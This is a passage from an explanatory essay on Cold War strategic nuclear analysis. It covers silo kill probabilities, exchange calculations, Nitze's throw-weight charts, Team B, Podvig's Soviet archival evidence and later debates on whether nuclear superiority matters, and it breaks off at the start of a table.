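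The Santa Fe analysts assumed that an attacker could solve the timing problem for two warheads per silo, but not for more. They also left out the possibility that the first explosion would weaken a silo enough for the second to destroy it from farther away, which could have led them to underestimate how many silos an attack would destroy.

### Uncertain hardness and aim

A silo's hardness was itself an estimate. Nobody had tested an operational silo by exploding a nuclear weapon next to it, and a treaty confined both countries' nuclear tests to underground sites. Two silos built to the same design could also differ in hardness because of the soil around them.

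Errors in estimating a silo's hardness have a proportionally larger effect on the results for less accurate missiles. If the silo in the example can withstand 2,000 psi instead of 1,000, the chance of destroying it with the warhead with a CEP of 0.20 falls from 50 percent to 35, a loss of almost a third. For the warhead with a CEP of 0.12, the chance falls from 85 percent to 70, a loss of less than a fifth. The Santa Fe analysts accordingly found that assuming harder silos made the Soviet ICBM force, with its large but less accurate warheads, look worse compared with the American one.

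Analysts who agreed on a silo's hardness could still disagree about how close an explosion had to be to destroy it. The Santa Fe formula requires a K of 15.7 for a 50 percent chance of destroying a 1,000-psi silo, while Leitenberg gives 21. With his figure, the less accurate warhead's chance is about 40 percent instead of 50.

CEP also leaves out any error that shifts all the warheads in the same direction. To aim a missile, planners needed the positions of the launcher and the target and a model of gravity along the flight path. The Santa Fe analysts thought surveyors could locate a land-based launcher to within a few feet, but planners had to work out the position of a distant target from overlapping photographs. Camera faults, cloud and rugged terrain could introduce errors. Submarines also had to find their own position at sea, which was the main reason their missiles were less accurate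 than ICBMs.

Neither country had ever fired a missile over the North Pole, the route an actual attack would take. American tests ran from California to Kwajalein in the Pacific, and Soviet ones ended in Kamchatka. According to Leitenberg, Schlesinger told the Senate in 1974 that accuracy might be 0.2 nautical miles worse in a war. If all of that were a shift in one direction, the chance of a half-megaton warhead with a CEP of 0.12 nautical miles destroying a 1,000-psi silo would fall from 85 to 39 percent. Warheads flying similar routes might share much of this error, so an attacker could not count on good shots to offset bad ones.

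### The American lead and the Soviet trend

The United States was well ahead on both of the CIA's measures in 1976. Its lead in the missile K factor had grown throughout the first half of the 1970s. The counterforce index was rising for both countries, but the United States kept a large lead, which the CIA attributed to the Minuteman III and the improved accuracy of the Minuteman II.

This lead did little to reassure critics such as Nitze, because American accuracy could not protect American silos from a first strike. A Minuteman silo's survival depended on its hardness and on the Soviet warheads aimed at it. If Soviet half-megaton warheads improved from a CEP of 0.20 nautical miles to 0.12, and American K factors rose by the same proportion as Soviet ones, the ratio between them would stay the same. But the chance that a 1,000-psi American silo would survive two perfectly reliable Soviet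 warheads would fall from 25 percent to 2 percent.

A K factor total also leaves out how many silos each side has to attack. In 1976, by Norris and Cochran's figures, the Soviet Union had 2,099 ICBM warheads, almost enough to aim two at each of the 1,054 American ICBMs. The United States had 2,144, but needed 3,078 to aim two at each of the 1,539 Soviet ICBMs. Many of the Soviet warheads were still on older, less accurate missiles, so the threat to the Minuteman force depended on how quickly the Soviet Union replaced those missiles.

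The argument was about future forces from the start. The CIA recalled that American officials in the late 1960s worried about what a MIRVed SS-9 might do to the Minuteman force, although Soviet missiles had little ability to destroy hardened targets until the 1970s. In 1978 the Santa Fe analysts projected that the two missile forces would have about the same average accuracy by 1986. If their ICBMs also became equally accurate, the Soviet warheads would have higher K factors because they were larger.

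Such projections were hard to check. The Santa Fe analysts warned that software changes could improve a missile's accuracy without the other side noticing. American observers also could not see the aim points in Soviet tests. According to Leitenberg, official estimates of the yield of each SS-18 MIRV warhead fell from 3 megatons to 600 kilotons by 1979, which would cut its K factor by about two-thirds if the CEP stayed the same. A 1985 intelligence estimate also found the SS-19 less accurate than officials had thought, which lowered the estimated chance of one of its warheads destroying a 2,000-psi silo from 51 to 32 percent.

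These revisions weakened the most alarming forecasts but did not disprove the trend. Leitenberg thought most published estimates of American losses were greatly exaggerated, but he still concluded that part of the American ICBM force was at risk by the mid-1980s.

Senator Edward Brooke had applied the same reasoning to American missiles. In 1969 he warned that once the United States had deployed MIRVs, further testing and better guidance could gradually give them the ability to destroy Soviet silos. In December of that year President Nixon assured him that no current programme had this aim. Brooke then proposed an amendment to the 1971 military budget that would have barred spending on any MIRV able to destroy a hardened target. By 1976 the CIA's graph of ICBM accuracy included a further improvement that the United States had planned for the Minuteman III.

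## Calculating what would survive a first strike

The kill-probability formula gives the odds of destroying one silo. To estimate the result of a whole attack, analysts applied it to every silo and subtracted the weapons each side had lost or fired. Leitenberg surveyed more than 40 of these exchange calculations and believed that federal research centres had produced even more in secret.

### How the calculation works

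The sum has four steps:

1. Decide who strikes first and how many warheads to aim at each target, usually two at each silo.
2. Multiply the number of silos by the chance that the warheads aimed at each one will destroy it.
3. Subtract the missiles destroyed on one side and the missiles fired on the other. Some models then repeat the steps for a counterattack.
4. Add up what each side has left, its residual force, and compare the totals.

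The last step requires choosing a unit of measurement, and that choice can determine which country appears to have won. Suppose Country A relies on large land-based missiles and Country B on submarines.

| Country | Missiles | Warheads on each | Throw-weight of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 300 heavy ICBMs | 8 | 16,000 pounds |
| A | 1,000 light ICBMs | 1 | 3,000 pounds |
| A | 800 submarine missiles | 1 | 2,000 pounds |
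| B | 1,000 ICBMs | 2 | 2,000 pounds |
| B | 500 submarine missiles | 10 | 3,000 pounds |

Assume that one warhead has a 72 percent chance of destroying a silo, that two have a 92 percent chance, and that every submarine is safely at sea. If A strikes first, it can use 250 heavy missiles to aim two warheads at each of B's silos, and B loses 920 ICBMs. If B strikes first, it can use 800 ICBMs to aim two warheads at each of A's heavy missiles and one at each light missile, and A loses 276 heavy missiles and 720 light ones.

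| Measure | Country | Before | After A strikes first | After B strikes first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missiles | A | 2,100 | 1,850 | 1,104 |
| Missiles | B | 1,500 | 580 | 700 |
| Warheads | A | 4,200 | 2,200 | 1,272 |
| Warheads | B | 7,000 | 5,160 | 5,400 |
| Throw-weight (million pounds) | A | 9.4 | 5.4 | 2.8 |
| Throw-weight (million pounds) | B | 3.5 | 1.7 | 1.9 |

When A strikes first, its lead in throw-weight grows from 2.7:1 to about 3.3:1, but B's lead in warheads also grows, from 1.7:1 to 2.3:1. Analysts in each country could therefore report that the attack had left their own side further ahead.

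Even with throw-weight as the unit, the ratio and the difference move in opposite directions. A's lead shrinks from 5.9 million pounds to 3.7 million, because A fires 4 million pounds of throw-weight to destroy 1.84 million. But the ratio moves in A's favour, because A uses 43 percent of its throw-weight to destroy 53 percent of B's. An attacker improves its ratio whenever it uses a smaller share of its own force than it destroys of the other side's.

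Both countries do better by striking first, but A depends more on doing so. If B strikes first, A's lead in throw-weight falls to 1.5 to 1. Leitenberg noted the same asymmetry in the real forces. The Soviet Union kept a larger share of its launchers and MIRV warheads in silos than the United States did, so an American first strike would have threatened a larger share of the Soviet force than a Soviet strike would have threatened of the American force.

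The other inputs include accuracy, yield, reliability and hardness. The Santa Fe Corporation analysts tested how changes in accuracy (measured as CEP), yield and hardness affected their first-strike results. Assumptions about behaviour can matter just as much. If half of B's submarines were in port and A destroyed them too, B would have 2,660 warheads left instead of 5,160, and A would lead in throw-weight by about six to one. If B instead launched its ICBMs as soon as it detected the attack, A's 2,000 warheads would hit empty silos.

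### Nitze's charts

In his January 1976 *Foreign Affairs* article "Assuring Strategic Stability in an Era of Détente", Nitze used an exchange calculation to argue that the SALT agreements would not stop the Soviet Union from gaining nuclear superiority. T. K. Jones, who had been Nitze's technical adviser at the SALT negotiations, did the calculations for each year from 1960 into the 1980s. Congress's Joint Committee on Defense Production reprinted the article in *Civil Preparedness and Limited Nuclear War* (1976).

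Jones assumed that the Soviet Union attacked American forces and that the United States fired back to destroy as much Soviet throw-weight as it could. He then compared the throw-weight that each side had left. Nitze defended the use of throw-weight by arguing that almost all the remaining targets would be soft, so accuracy would no longer matter much.

The charts included submarines and bombers. Jones gave each B-52 a throw-weight of 10,000 pounds and each planned B-1 bomber about 19,000. He treated three short-range missiles as equal to one Minuteman III. He counted only the bombers on alert, 40 percent of the B-52s and 60 percent of the B-1s, and reduced these totals further to allow for Soviet air defences.

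In Jones's results, the American advantage peaked in 1964. By mid-1968 the two forces had about the same throw-weight before an attack, but the United States would still have had more after an exchange. As late as 1970, a Soviet first strike would have left the United States with a substantial lead. From 1973 the Soviet Union could finish ahead, and from 1976 it could increase its ratio of advantage by attacking. By 1977, Nitze wrote, the Soviet Union would have enough throw-weight left after the exchange to attack Chinese and European nuclear forces, the American population and conventional military targets, and still have more than the United States.

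Nitze did not publish Jones's full assumptions, partly because some of the data were secret. He wrote that he had checked them carefully and that the trend was valid because Jones had used the same method for every year. But a consistent method can produce a misleading trend if estimates of Soviet missile accuracy are less reliable for later years.

According to one footnote, a one-megaton warhead with a CEP of an eighth of a nautical mile (about 230 metres) would have an 85 percent chance of destroying a 1,500-psi silo, if the warhead worked. Two warheads would have a 92 percent chance after allowing for failures, which implies a reliability of about 85 percent. Attacking 1,000 silos with two warheads each, at 2,000 pounds of throw-weight per warhead, would need 4 million pounds. Nitze expected the Soviet Union to have just under 10 million pounds on its MIRVed missiles alone.

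The arithmetic is sound, and the Santa Fe formula gives a similar chance for one warhead, 88 percent. But Nitze put the throw-weight of a Minuteman III at about 2,000 pounds in the same footnote, so the attack would use more than twice as much throw-weight as it destroyed. Nitze considered this less important than the Soviet reserve of about 6 million pounds and the rising Soviet ratio.

### From a calculation to a threat

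Nitze feared that Soviet leaders would take more risks in a crisis if they knew that a nuclear exchange would leave them ahead, though he did not expect them to want a war. *The Nitze Scenario*, a chapter of the biography *America's Cold Warrior*, describes the choice he imagined for an American president after a Soviet attack on American ICBMs. The president could surrender, or could order submarines and bombers to attack Soviet cities, after which the Soviet Union would still have enough weapons to destroy American cities.

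Nitze based part of this argument on the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. He thought Soviet leaders had probably asked their generals how a nuclear exchange would end and learned that the United States would win. In his view, they then decided to seek the same advantage. He admitted he could not prove this.

Nitze wanted an American force strong enough that even a successful Soviet first strike would leave the two sides roughly even. Among other remedies, he proposed building thousands of cheap shelters and moving a smaller number of missiles among them at random. In his example, the Soviet Union would need 8 million pounds of throw-weight to aim one 800-pound warhead at each of 10,000 shelters, and would destroy 72 percent of them. Attacking the existing silos would take half as much throw-weight and destroy 92 percent of them. Nitze estimated that the shelter system would cost about $1.5 billion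 a year for eight to ten years.

He also conceded that the weaker side could still deter an attack despite an unfavourable ratio if it had many warheads left, could control them and could threaten most of the other side's important targets. The dispute was therefore partly about whether the surviving American force would meet these conditions.

### The replies

Jan Lodal, Kissinger's former arms control adviser, replied in the April 1976 issue of *Foreign Affairs* with "Assuring Strategic Stability: An Alternative View". Podvig cites it in his account of the experts who questioned the relevance of residual throw-weight. Lodal emphasised the American lead in warheads. A critic who did so could accept Nitze's estimate of Soviet throw-weight and still deny that the United States had lost the exchange, because counting the remaining warheads would give a different result.

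Leitenberg divided Nitze's case into three claims and contrasted them with the views of five critics: Richard Garwin, Paul Warnke, Herbert Scoville, Bernard Brodie and McGeorge Bundy.

| Nitze's claim | The critics' answer |
|---|---|
| A Soviet attack on American ICBMs would succeed | It would not succeed with the forces of the time, and perhaps never could |
| The president would not retaliate, for fear of losing American cities | Nobody could assume this, and Soviet leaders would have to expect retaliation |
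| The Soviet Union could therefore coerce the United States in a crisis | A secure ability to destroy Soviet society was enough to deter an attack |

Garwin, a physicist at IBM who advised the government on weapons, thought that cheap defences could defeat an attack on silos. In a paper that the Joint Committee on Defense Production printed with Nitze's article, he proposed surrounding each silo with thin steel rods two feet apart. A fast warhead designed to explode when it hit the ground would probably strike a rod first and break up without a nuclear explosion. The steel would cost about $60,000. He also suggested firing ten tons of steel pellets into the path of an arriving warhead.

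These were proposals, so they did not show that the existing silos were safe. Garwin acknowledged that earlier explosions could clear the rods away, and that the treaty limiting missile defences appeared to forbid the pellets. His argument was more useful as a warning that, if the defender can cheaply change the odds for each silo, a ten-year projection that holds them fixed may be badly wrong.

A Soviet planner could hardly count on an American president to treat an attack on the silos as part of a limited exchange and not retaliate, because it could kill so many Americans. According to Garwin, Schlesinger told Congress in 1974 that an attack with a single one-megaton weapon on each silo might kill about 800,000 people. Later studies that assumed a militarily effective attack put the number between 3.5 million and 22 million.

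Nitze's view of retaliation also depended on Soviet civil defence. In July 1976 he cited a recent study to tell the presidential candidate Jimmy Carter and his advisers that by the mid-1980s American retaliation might kill only 4.5 percent of the Soviet population. Cyrus Vance and Harold Brown, who later became Carter's secretaries of state and defense, and others at the meeting called this a worst case that relied on questionable assumptions about Soviet civil defence and American targeting.

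The figure is far below the Pentagon's earlier estimate that 100 one-megaton weapons would kill 15 percent. Large evacuations could explain some of the difference, but emptying Soviet cities would take time and be hard to hide. The United States could use the warning to send more submarines to sea and put more bombers on alert. A calculation that combines evacuated Soviet cities with American forces on ordinary alert therefore gives the Soviet Union the benefits of both preparation and surprise.

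### Residual forces in the intelligence estimates

According to Podvig, American intelligence agencies adopted residual measures, which estimate the forces that would remain after a nuclear exchange, around 1976–77. An estimate issued in early 1978 called trends in these remaining forces "highly relevant" to deterrence. The agencies did not drop the measures until 1981.

In 1976 George H. W. Bush, the director of the CIA, allowed a group of outside experts to write their own assessment from the same intelligence that government analysts used. The group, known as Team B, included Nitze and the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, who wrote its final report. The report argued that the Soviet Union wanted to be able to launch a successful first strike. Someone leaked it to the press soon after Carter won the election. Later official estimates adopted some of its conclusions, including the view that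 Soviet leaders aimed to fight and win a nuclear war.

Team B also challenged the official estimates of Soviet accuracy. After 1976 the agencies generally lowered their estimated CEP for the first Soviet MIRVed missiles from 470 metres to about 400. This moved the estimate further from the 650 to 700 metres given in Soviet documents, although Podvig thought the change too small to make much difference by itself.

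A larger mistake followed in October 1977, when the Soviet Union began testing improved versions of the SS-17, SS-18 and SS-19. American analysts apparently took these for a new generation of missiles not expected until the early or middle 1980s. The analysts assigned the missiles the accuracy they had predicted for that generation, a CEP of about 220 to 280 metres. This error came from misidentifying the missiles, though Team B may have made the agencies more willing to expect the worst.

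The resulting projections heavily favored the Soviet Union. In 1978 the intelligence agencies estimated that about 650 of the Soviet Union's 1,400 ICBMs could survive an American first strike. They projected that by 1988 no more than about 17 of 1,000 American ICBMs would survive a Soviet attack with two warheads on each silo. The projection for American ICBMs required very reliable Soviet warheads. If each warhead had a 15 percent chance of failing, both would fail at 2.25 percent of the silos, so about 22 missiles would survive even if every working warhead hit its target.

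Critics of SALT II used such projections to warn of a "window of vulnerability". They expected it to open in the early 1980s, when Soviet missiles would be able to destroy most American ICBMs, and to close later in the decade, when the United States would have new missiles. A common version of the claim was that the Soviet Union could destroy 90 percent of the American ICBM force with 210 of its 1,400 ICBMs. With ten warheads each, 210 missiles would carry 2,100 warheads, about two for each of the 1,054 American silos.

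But the intelligence also contained evidence against the wider conclusion. Podvig quotes a December 1980 estimate that American submarines and bombers could destroy more than 70 percent of Soviet economic value without the ICBMs.

In 1983 a commission appointed by President Ronald Reagan and led by the retired general Brent Scowcroft largely ended the debate. It judged that a disarming Soviet attack was virtually impossible and recommended putting the new MX missile in existing Minuteman silos, which would have been an odd choice if deterrence had depended on those silos surviving. Leitenberg summarised the commission as holding that one part of the force could be vulnerable as long as the others were not.

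### What the Soviet documents showed

Podvig tested the American estimates in 2008 against Soviet records of missile tests, silos and plans.

| Subject | American estimate | Soviet documents |
|---|---|---|
| CEP of the improved SS-17, SS-18 and SS-19 | 220–280 metres | 350–400 metres |
| Hardness of the strongest Soviet silos | 5,000 psi or more | 1,500 psi |
| Soviet ICBMs able to survive an American first strike in the late 1970s | About 650 | About 300 |
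| Soviet ICBM warheads in the 1980s | About 10,000 by 1988 | A planned 6,200–6,500 |

The difference in accuracy greatly changes how many missiles would survive. By the Santa Fe formula, two half-megaton warheads per silo, with 85 percent reliability and a CEP of 220 to 280 metres, would destroy 76 to 88 percent of 1,500-psi silos, leaving about 120 to 240 of 1,000 American missiles. With a CEP of 350 to 400 metres, they would destroy 52 to 62 percent, leaving about 380 to 480 missiles.

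Podvig used a similar model with the actual Soviet force and found that in 1991 the Soviet Union had barely reached the capability that American intelligence had credited it with ten years earlier. When he used the American figures for accuracy and yield, his results agreed with the official projections, which is good evidence that the inputs caused the difference.

The Soviet silos were also much weaker than American analysts believed. In 1979 only 334 of 1,398 could withstand 1,500 psi, and 520 could withstand no more than 30 psi. A half-megaton warhead with a CEP of 0.12 nautical miles has a 77 percent chance of destroying a 1,500-psi silo but only a 48 percent chance against a 5,000-psi one. American analysts therefore overestimated both how many American missiles the Soviet Union could destroy and how many Soviet missiles would survive an American strike. Both errors made the Soviet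 residual force look stronger than the American one.

Podvig's evidence shows that the danger to the Minuteman force arrived about ten years later than American officials had predicted. He also concluded that the window of vulnerability had never existed and that Soviet ICBMs could never have destroyed most of the Minuteman force. The second conclusion is too strong, because the capability he says the Soviet Union reached in 1991 was enough to destroy 75 to 80 percent of the silos, according to the American estimate of a decade earlier.

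Podvig's figures have other weaknesses. Most come from one archive, the papers of Vitalii Kataev, who advised the Communist Party's secretary for the defence industry from 1974 to 1990. Kataev had access to official records, but the collection includes his own notes as well as copies of documents. The Soviet military also recorded a missile's maximum error instead of its CEP, so Podvig divided the maximum error by about 2.3 to get the CEP.

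The test flights covered about 6,300 kilometres, while the distance between Soviet and American missile bases was 8,000 to 9,000. Podvig lacked the details needed to correct for this, but the correction would probably strengthen his case, because missiles usually become less accurate over longer distances. He also assumed no fratricide, which made the Soviet attack look more effective than it might have been.

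The comparison of silo hardness is less direct, because researchers derived the American figures of 5,000 psi and above from codes in a NATO target list. Podvig's comparison of surviving missiles is also hard to follow. He says about 300 Soviet ICBMs could have retaliated in 1979, about 40 percent fewer than the American estimate, but 300 is 54 percent below the 1978 estimate of 650 that he cites. He may have meant a different estimate.

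The documents also show that Soviet designers worked to ensure that these missiles could be fired two and a half to three minutes after a nuclear attack on their silos, an ability most useful for retaliation. In 1980 the Soviet Union shelved a guided warhead that would have greatly improved accuracy. Podvig inferred that it was mainly trying to build a force that could survive an attack. This weakens Team B's account of Soviet intentions but does not fully answer Nitze, who feared that Soviet leaders might use a nuclear advantage for political pressure whatever their original reason for building the missiles.

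### Wrong inputs and wrong inferences

Better intelligence could have corrected the estimates of missile accuracy (CEP) and silo hardness, but not the assumption that a country cannot retaliate once it loses its ICBMs. The Scowcroft Commission rejected that assumption in 1983, 25 years before Podvig published the Soviet figures.

Suppose a surprise attack in 1976 had destroyed every American ICBM, every submarine in port and every bomber not on alert. By Norris and Cochran's count, American submarines carried 4,688 warheads and bombers 3,850. With half the submarines at sea and 40 percent of the bombers on alert, the United States would still have had about 3,900 warheads, before allowing for failures and Soviet air defences. If the submarine warheads averaged 50 kilotons and 85 percent of them worked, they alone would have delivered about 270 equivalent megatons, more than the 200 or so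 that McNamara's population standard required.

Nitze's charts avoided this mistake because Jones counted submarines and bombers. But they measured throw-weight, which gave little credit to small warheads that could still destroy a city. More accurate inputs would have changed the curves, but even a perfect calculation of residual throw-weight could not show whether a US president would retaliate, or whether Soviet leaders would attack despite that risk.

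Schlesinger made the strongest remaining argument for worrying about the silos. According to the Department of Defense history, he argued that a president who had lost the Minuteman force could not easily answer a limited attack in kind. The Soviet documents weaken this argument too, because if 380 to 480 Minuteman missiles had survived, the president would still have had hundreds of accurate warheads for a limited reply.

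## Who argued for which measure, and whether the numbers mattered

In 1974 Paul Doty, a Harvard professor who worked on arms control, said that an American hawk would argue throw-weight, but "if you are a dove, you argue warheads". Hawks wanted larger American forces and doves favoured restraint. Time's *Arming to Disarm in the Age of Detente*, which quoted him, reported that Soviet missiles had up to 120 percent more throw-weight and that American missiles carried almost twice as many warheads. Each camp could therefore cite a true figure to support the policy it wanted.

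Doty implied that people picked a measure to suit a policy they already favored, but they might instead have drawn both from a theory of deterrence. One way to tell is to look at what they did when the figures changed.

### Who changed measures

| Person | Date | Measure | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robert McNamara | 1965–67 | Damage to Soviet society after a surprise attack | The United States had enough weapons |
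| Edward Brooke | 1969 | Ability of American MIRVs to destroy silos | The United States should not develop it |
| Thomas Moorer | March 1973 | Warheads | The American lead would last, but the Soviet Union could narrow it |
| James Schlesinger | 1974 | Throw-weight | Large Soviet missiles endangered the Minuteman force |
| Paul Nitze | January 1976 | Throw-weight left after an exchange | The Soviet Union was moving ahead |
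| Jan Lodal | April 1976 | Warheads | Nitze's measure hid American strengths |

Schlesinger, Nitze and Lodal fit Doty's description, but Moorer and Brooke do not. Moorer was the country's senior military officer and worried about Soviet growth, yet he relied on warhead counts because he thought the United States would soon trail on every other measure. Brooke wanted restraint, and he measured the ability to destroy missile silos because he wanted to limit it.

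The best evidence that people switched measures comes from the critics of SALT II. In the mid-1970s, when the United States had a clear lead in accuracy, they emphasised throw-weight. After American intelligence judged that new Soviet missiles were much more accurate, they talked more about how few American silos would survive an attack. The change helped their case, but it was also reasonable, since a heavy missile is a greater threat to silos once it is accurate. New technology had made people change measures before, as when MIRVs led them away from launcher counts.

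Henry Kissinger had questioned whether vulnerable ICBMs mattered, but in his memoirs, which Time excerpted in *The Detente Dilemma*, he wrote that by 1973 the Soviet Union had parity in delivery vehicles and superiority in throw-weight, which made an American threat of nuclear war less credible. The passage leaves out the American lead in warheads, which was growing at the time. But he used the figures to argue for stronger conventional forces, not for more missiles.

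Nitze relied on theory more than the others did when choosing his measure, because he wanted a balance in which neither side would gain by firing first. He applied the same measure to every year from 1960, including the years when it favoured the United States. He also imagined replacing existing ICBMs with tiny ones, which would have eliminated most of the United States' own land-based missile throw-weight. McNamara had a theory too, although his standard also helped him resist the Air Force's budget requests.

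Doty's remark therefore described the public argument in 1974 well, but it was a poor guide to why each person took part. Analysts knew well that people could count selectively. Thomas Brown put the phrase "number mysticism" in the title of a 1977 essay on the strategic balance. *Static Indicators and the Ranking of Strategic Forces* (Richelson, 1982) showed how much the ranking of arsenals depended on the analyst's choice of index.

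### How Soviet officers measured the balance

Soviet officers had their own measures. *Soviet Strategic Nuclear Measures of Effectiveness* (Levy 1992), a study for the US Air Force, reconstructed four of them from Soviet military writing, mostly from the 1960s and 1970s. Nobody in the West knew which formulas the Soviet General Staff used, and Levy had to apply the reconstructed measures to Western estimates of the two forces.

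Soviet writers called such a measure a "correlation of nuclear forces". It is the Soviet total divided by the American total, so a result above 1 means the Soviet Union is ahead.

| Measure | What goes into each side's total | When the Soviet Union drew level |
|---|---|---|
| Quantitative | Number of warheads | 1984 |
| Equivalent TNT | Each warhead's yield to the two-thirds power | 1972 |
| Anureyev's | Equivalent TNT, reduced for launchers destroyed on the ground and weapons stopped by defences | 1966 if the Soviet Union strikes first, 1984 if the United States does |
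| Destruction potential | Expected destructive hits on targets of a given hardness | Not calculated |

The equivalent TNT measure is the American measure, equivalent megatonnage, without the CIA's lower exponent for weapons above a megaton, so it gave more weight to the largest Soviet missiles. By this measure, the Soviet lead peaked at about 1.8 to 1 in 1984.

Major-General I. I. Anureyev proposed the next measure in 1967 in *Military Thought*, the General Staff's journal. For each type of launcher, the analyst multiplies three numbers and then adds up the results for each side:

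Equivalent TNT × chance of surviving on the ground × chance of getting past defences

Suppose each side has 5,000 units of equivalent TNT. The Soviet Union has all its units on missiles, which always get through. The United States has 3,000 on missiles and 2,000 on bombers, and 70 percent of the bombers get through. Levy took his survival rates from Anureyev's article: 80 percent for the side that strikes first and 40 percent for the other side. If the Soviet Union strikes first, it can deliver 4,000 units and the United States can deliver 1,760, a Soviet-to-US ratio of 2.3. If the United States strikes first, the Soviet Union can deliver 2,000 and the United States 3,520, a ratio of 0.57. Which side strikes first changes the ratio by a factor of four, although the initial forces are the same.

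Other Soviet officers soon wrote that the formula only looked simple, because estimating a launcher's chance of survival was itself complex. The formula also left out the hardness of targets, so it was of little use for judging attacks on silos.

The destruction potential measure dealt with hardness. In Levy's reconstruction, a warhead's score against one target is:

u = 0.69 × (LR/CEP)²

LR is the lethal radius. The chance of destroying the target is 1 − e^(−u), which is the Santa Fe analysts' formula in another form. A half-megaton warhead with a CEP of 0.12 nautical miles has a score, u, of 1.93 against a 1,000-psi silo. Adding up the scores instead of the chances therefore repeats a flaw in the K factor, because it credits this warhead with destroying 1.93 silos when it can destroy at most one.

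Levy concluded that the General Staff probably relied mainly on destruction potential but still used the simple warhead count because it was familiar. Her best evidence is a 1980 Soviet naval article that criticised destruction potential as though officers already used it.

Her other evidence is weaker because it concerns the average warhead, while the measure compares totals. Between 1974 and 1980 the average equivalent TNT of a Soviet ICBM warhead fell from 2.4 to 0.82, which Levy thought unlikely if Soviet planners had been trying to maximise equivalent TNT. The Soviet total was still growing, though, and the average can fall much faster than the total. For example, replacing one 20-megaton warhead with ten half-megaton ones reduces the average by more than 90 percent and the total by only 15 percent.

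Levy also noted that Soviet writers dated parity to the early 1970s and said it had lasted through the decade. None of the three measures she calculated fits that account. She did not calculate destruction potential, so her figures don't show whether it fits. A simple count of launchers fits better than all three. By the Santa Fe analysts' count, the Soviet Union matched the United States in 1972, and its lead in the later 1970s was only about 10 to 22 percent.

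Soviet diplomats also invoked the principle of "equality and equal security", which appears in the preamble to SALT II. They argued that equal totals would leave the Soviet Union less secure, because it also faced American aircraft near its borders and British, French and Chinese nuclear weapons. They wanted to add those weapons to the American side of the ratio. If the United States had 2,000 launchers and the other forces amounted to 400, the Soviet Union would need 2,400 to be equal. The principle included no rule for how much each of these forces should count, so it could justify almost any Soviet total.

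The calculations seem to have influenced some decisions. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, a former chief of the General Staff, recalled a debate in the mid-1960s about whether the Soviet Union had favoured missiles too much over bombers. Calculations showed that changing the mix would cost more than improving the existing force. But Soviet officers knew that a favourable ratio did not guarantee victory. In 1969 a colonel pointed out in *Military Thought* that the United States had far more weapons than its enemy in Vietnam and was still at an impasse.

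### The argument from appearances

Schlesinger and the strategist Edward Luttwak argued that visible totals matter because allies and rivals react to them. Any foreign leader could read a table of launchers, while few would study an exchange calculation. If the table showed the United States falling behind, allies might lose confidence in American protection and Soviet leaders might press harder in a dispute, even if the American deterrent was sound. On this view, simple totals could have the greatest political effect because they were the ones people knew, even though specialists distrusted them.

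The argument explains why a government might care about a militarily meaningless gap, but not which gap it should close. In 1976 the Soviet Union led in launchers and the United States led in warheads, so a foreign minister could have concluded that either side was ahead. *The Nuclear Balance Is What States Make of It* (Logan 2022) uses archives and interviews to show that American and Soviet leaders interpreted the balance inconsistently and subjectively. This supports the claim that beliefs matter, but it also makes it doubtful that a government can produce the belief it wants by matching a particular total.

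Governments also help create the appearances they worry about. When an American official warns Congress that the United States is behind in throw-weight, its allies hear the warning too.

Recent evidence is mixed. In the Hudson Institute's *Beyond the Nuclear Balance*, Andrew Krepinevich found that the combined growth of Russian and Chinese forces had not yet seriously worried American allies, and that none had made a significant attempt to build its own weapons. Russia and China had also acted more freely over the previous decade without any major shift in the nuclear balance. But Chinese writings described an American advantage, and Krepinevich thought China was expanding its force partly to remove it. Rivals therefore seem to have paid more attention to the balance than allies did, although China may be responding to what American weapons can do rather than to how many there are.

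### What superiority could achieve

At a press conference in Moscow in July 1974, after Soviet leaders rejected equal throw-weight for MIRVed missiles, Kissinger asked, "What in the name of God is strategic superiority?" He wanted to know what anyone could do with it when both sides had so many weapons. He later said he regretted the remark.

The political scientist Robert Jervis developed the same doubt into a theory, including in "Why Nuclear Superiority Doesn't Matter" (1979–80). He argued that once each side can absorb an attack and still destroy the other, extra weapons save neither from destruction. The outcome of a crisis then depends on resolve, meaning how much each side cares about the dispute and how much risk it will accept. *Just Like Yesterday* (2023) traces the wider theory of the "nuclear revolution", which starts from the premise that nuclear-armed states cannot win a war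 against each other and concludes that they should feel more secure and have less reason to compete in arms.

Under the theory, a country still has to calculate how many of its weapons would survive an attack, but only to check that the number is above a threshold. If 3,900 American warheads would survive and a few hundred are enough to destroy Soviet society, it makes little difference whether the Soviet Union has 3,000 left or 6,000.

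Critics of the theory reply that some nuclear wars would be much worse than others. A country that could destroy many of its enemy's weapons before they were launched might lose 20 million people instead of 100 million. If its leaders believed this, they might run a slightly greater risk of war, and an opponent who knew this might back down sooner. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) described this reasoning but answered that superiority has often failed to bring the promised advantages.

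Preble and Ruiz (2026), in *Why Strategic Superiority (Still) Doesn't Matter*, make a fuller case against it. They separate deterrence, which discourages an opponent from acting, from compellence, which forces an opponent to act or to stop. A force that can retaliate is enough to deter an attack on the homeland, and they argue that seeking more alarms the other side, which then builds more weapons or hides them better. The political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press had conceded part of this in 2006. They thought the United States was close to being able to disarm its rivals, but warned that a rival who feared a disarming attack might act rashly in a crisis. By 2020 they were arguing that competing for nuclear advantages was rational.

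Preble and Ruiz limit their argument to attacks on a country's own territory, where few people doubt that it would retaliate. They set aside the American promise to defend allies, which they acknowledge drove much of Cold War strategy. Many advocates of superiority care most about that promise. An American president might hesitate to risk Boston to defend Berlin, but less so if American forces could limit the damage to Boston. Limiting the damage would require a large advantage in the ability to destroy enemy weapons, which the United States could not get merely by having more warheads or throw-weight.

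### Testing superiority against past crises

In *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve* (2013), Matthew Kroenig, a political scientist at Georgetown University, tried to settle whether the numbers mattered by using statistics. He treated a crisis as a contest in risk-taking. The side with the larger arsenal expects to suffer less in a nuclear war, so it should be willing to take more risk and win more often.

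Kroenig examined 20 crises between 1946 and 2001, which involved 26 pairs of nuclear-armed opponents. Each pair appears twice, once from each country's side, which gives 52 observations. A country counts as superior if its arsenal was larger than its opponent's. Any outcome short of victory, including a compromise, counts the same as a defeat. After allowing for conventional strength, the stakes and other factors, he found that superior states were more likely to win.

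Higgins, Huff and Strezhnev (2013) repeated the analysis in a draft paper, *Survivability not Superiority*, and found an error. The two entries for each pair of countries are not independent, because if one country wins a crisis, its opponent cannot. Kroenig had grouped the entries to try to correct for this, but his data contained 17 groups instead of 26. The table shows the p-value, the probability of finding at least as strong an association by chance if superiority made no difference. Researchers usually want it below 0.05.

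| Calculation | p-value |
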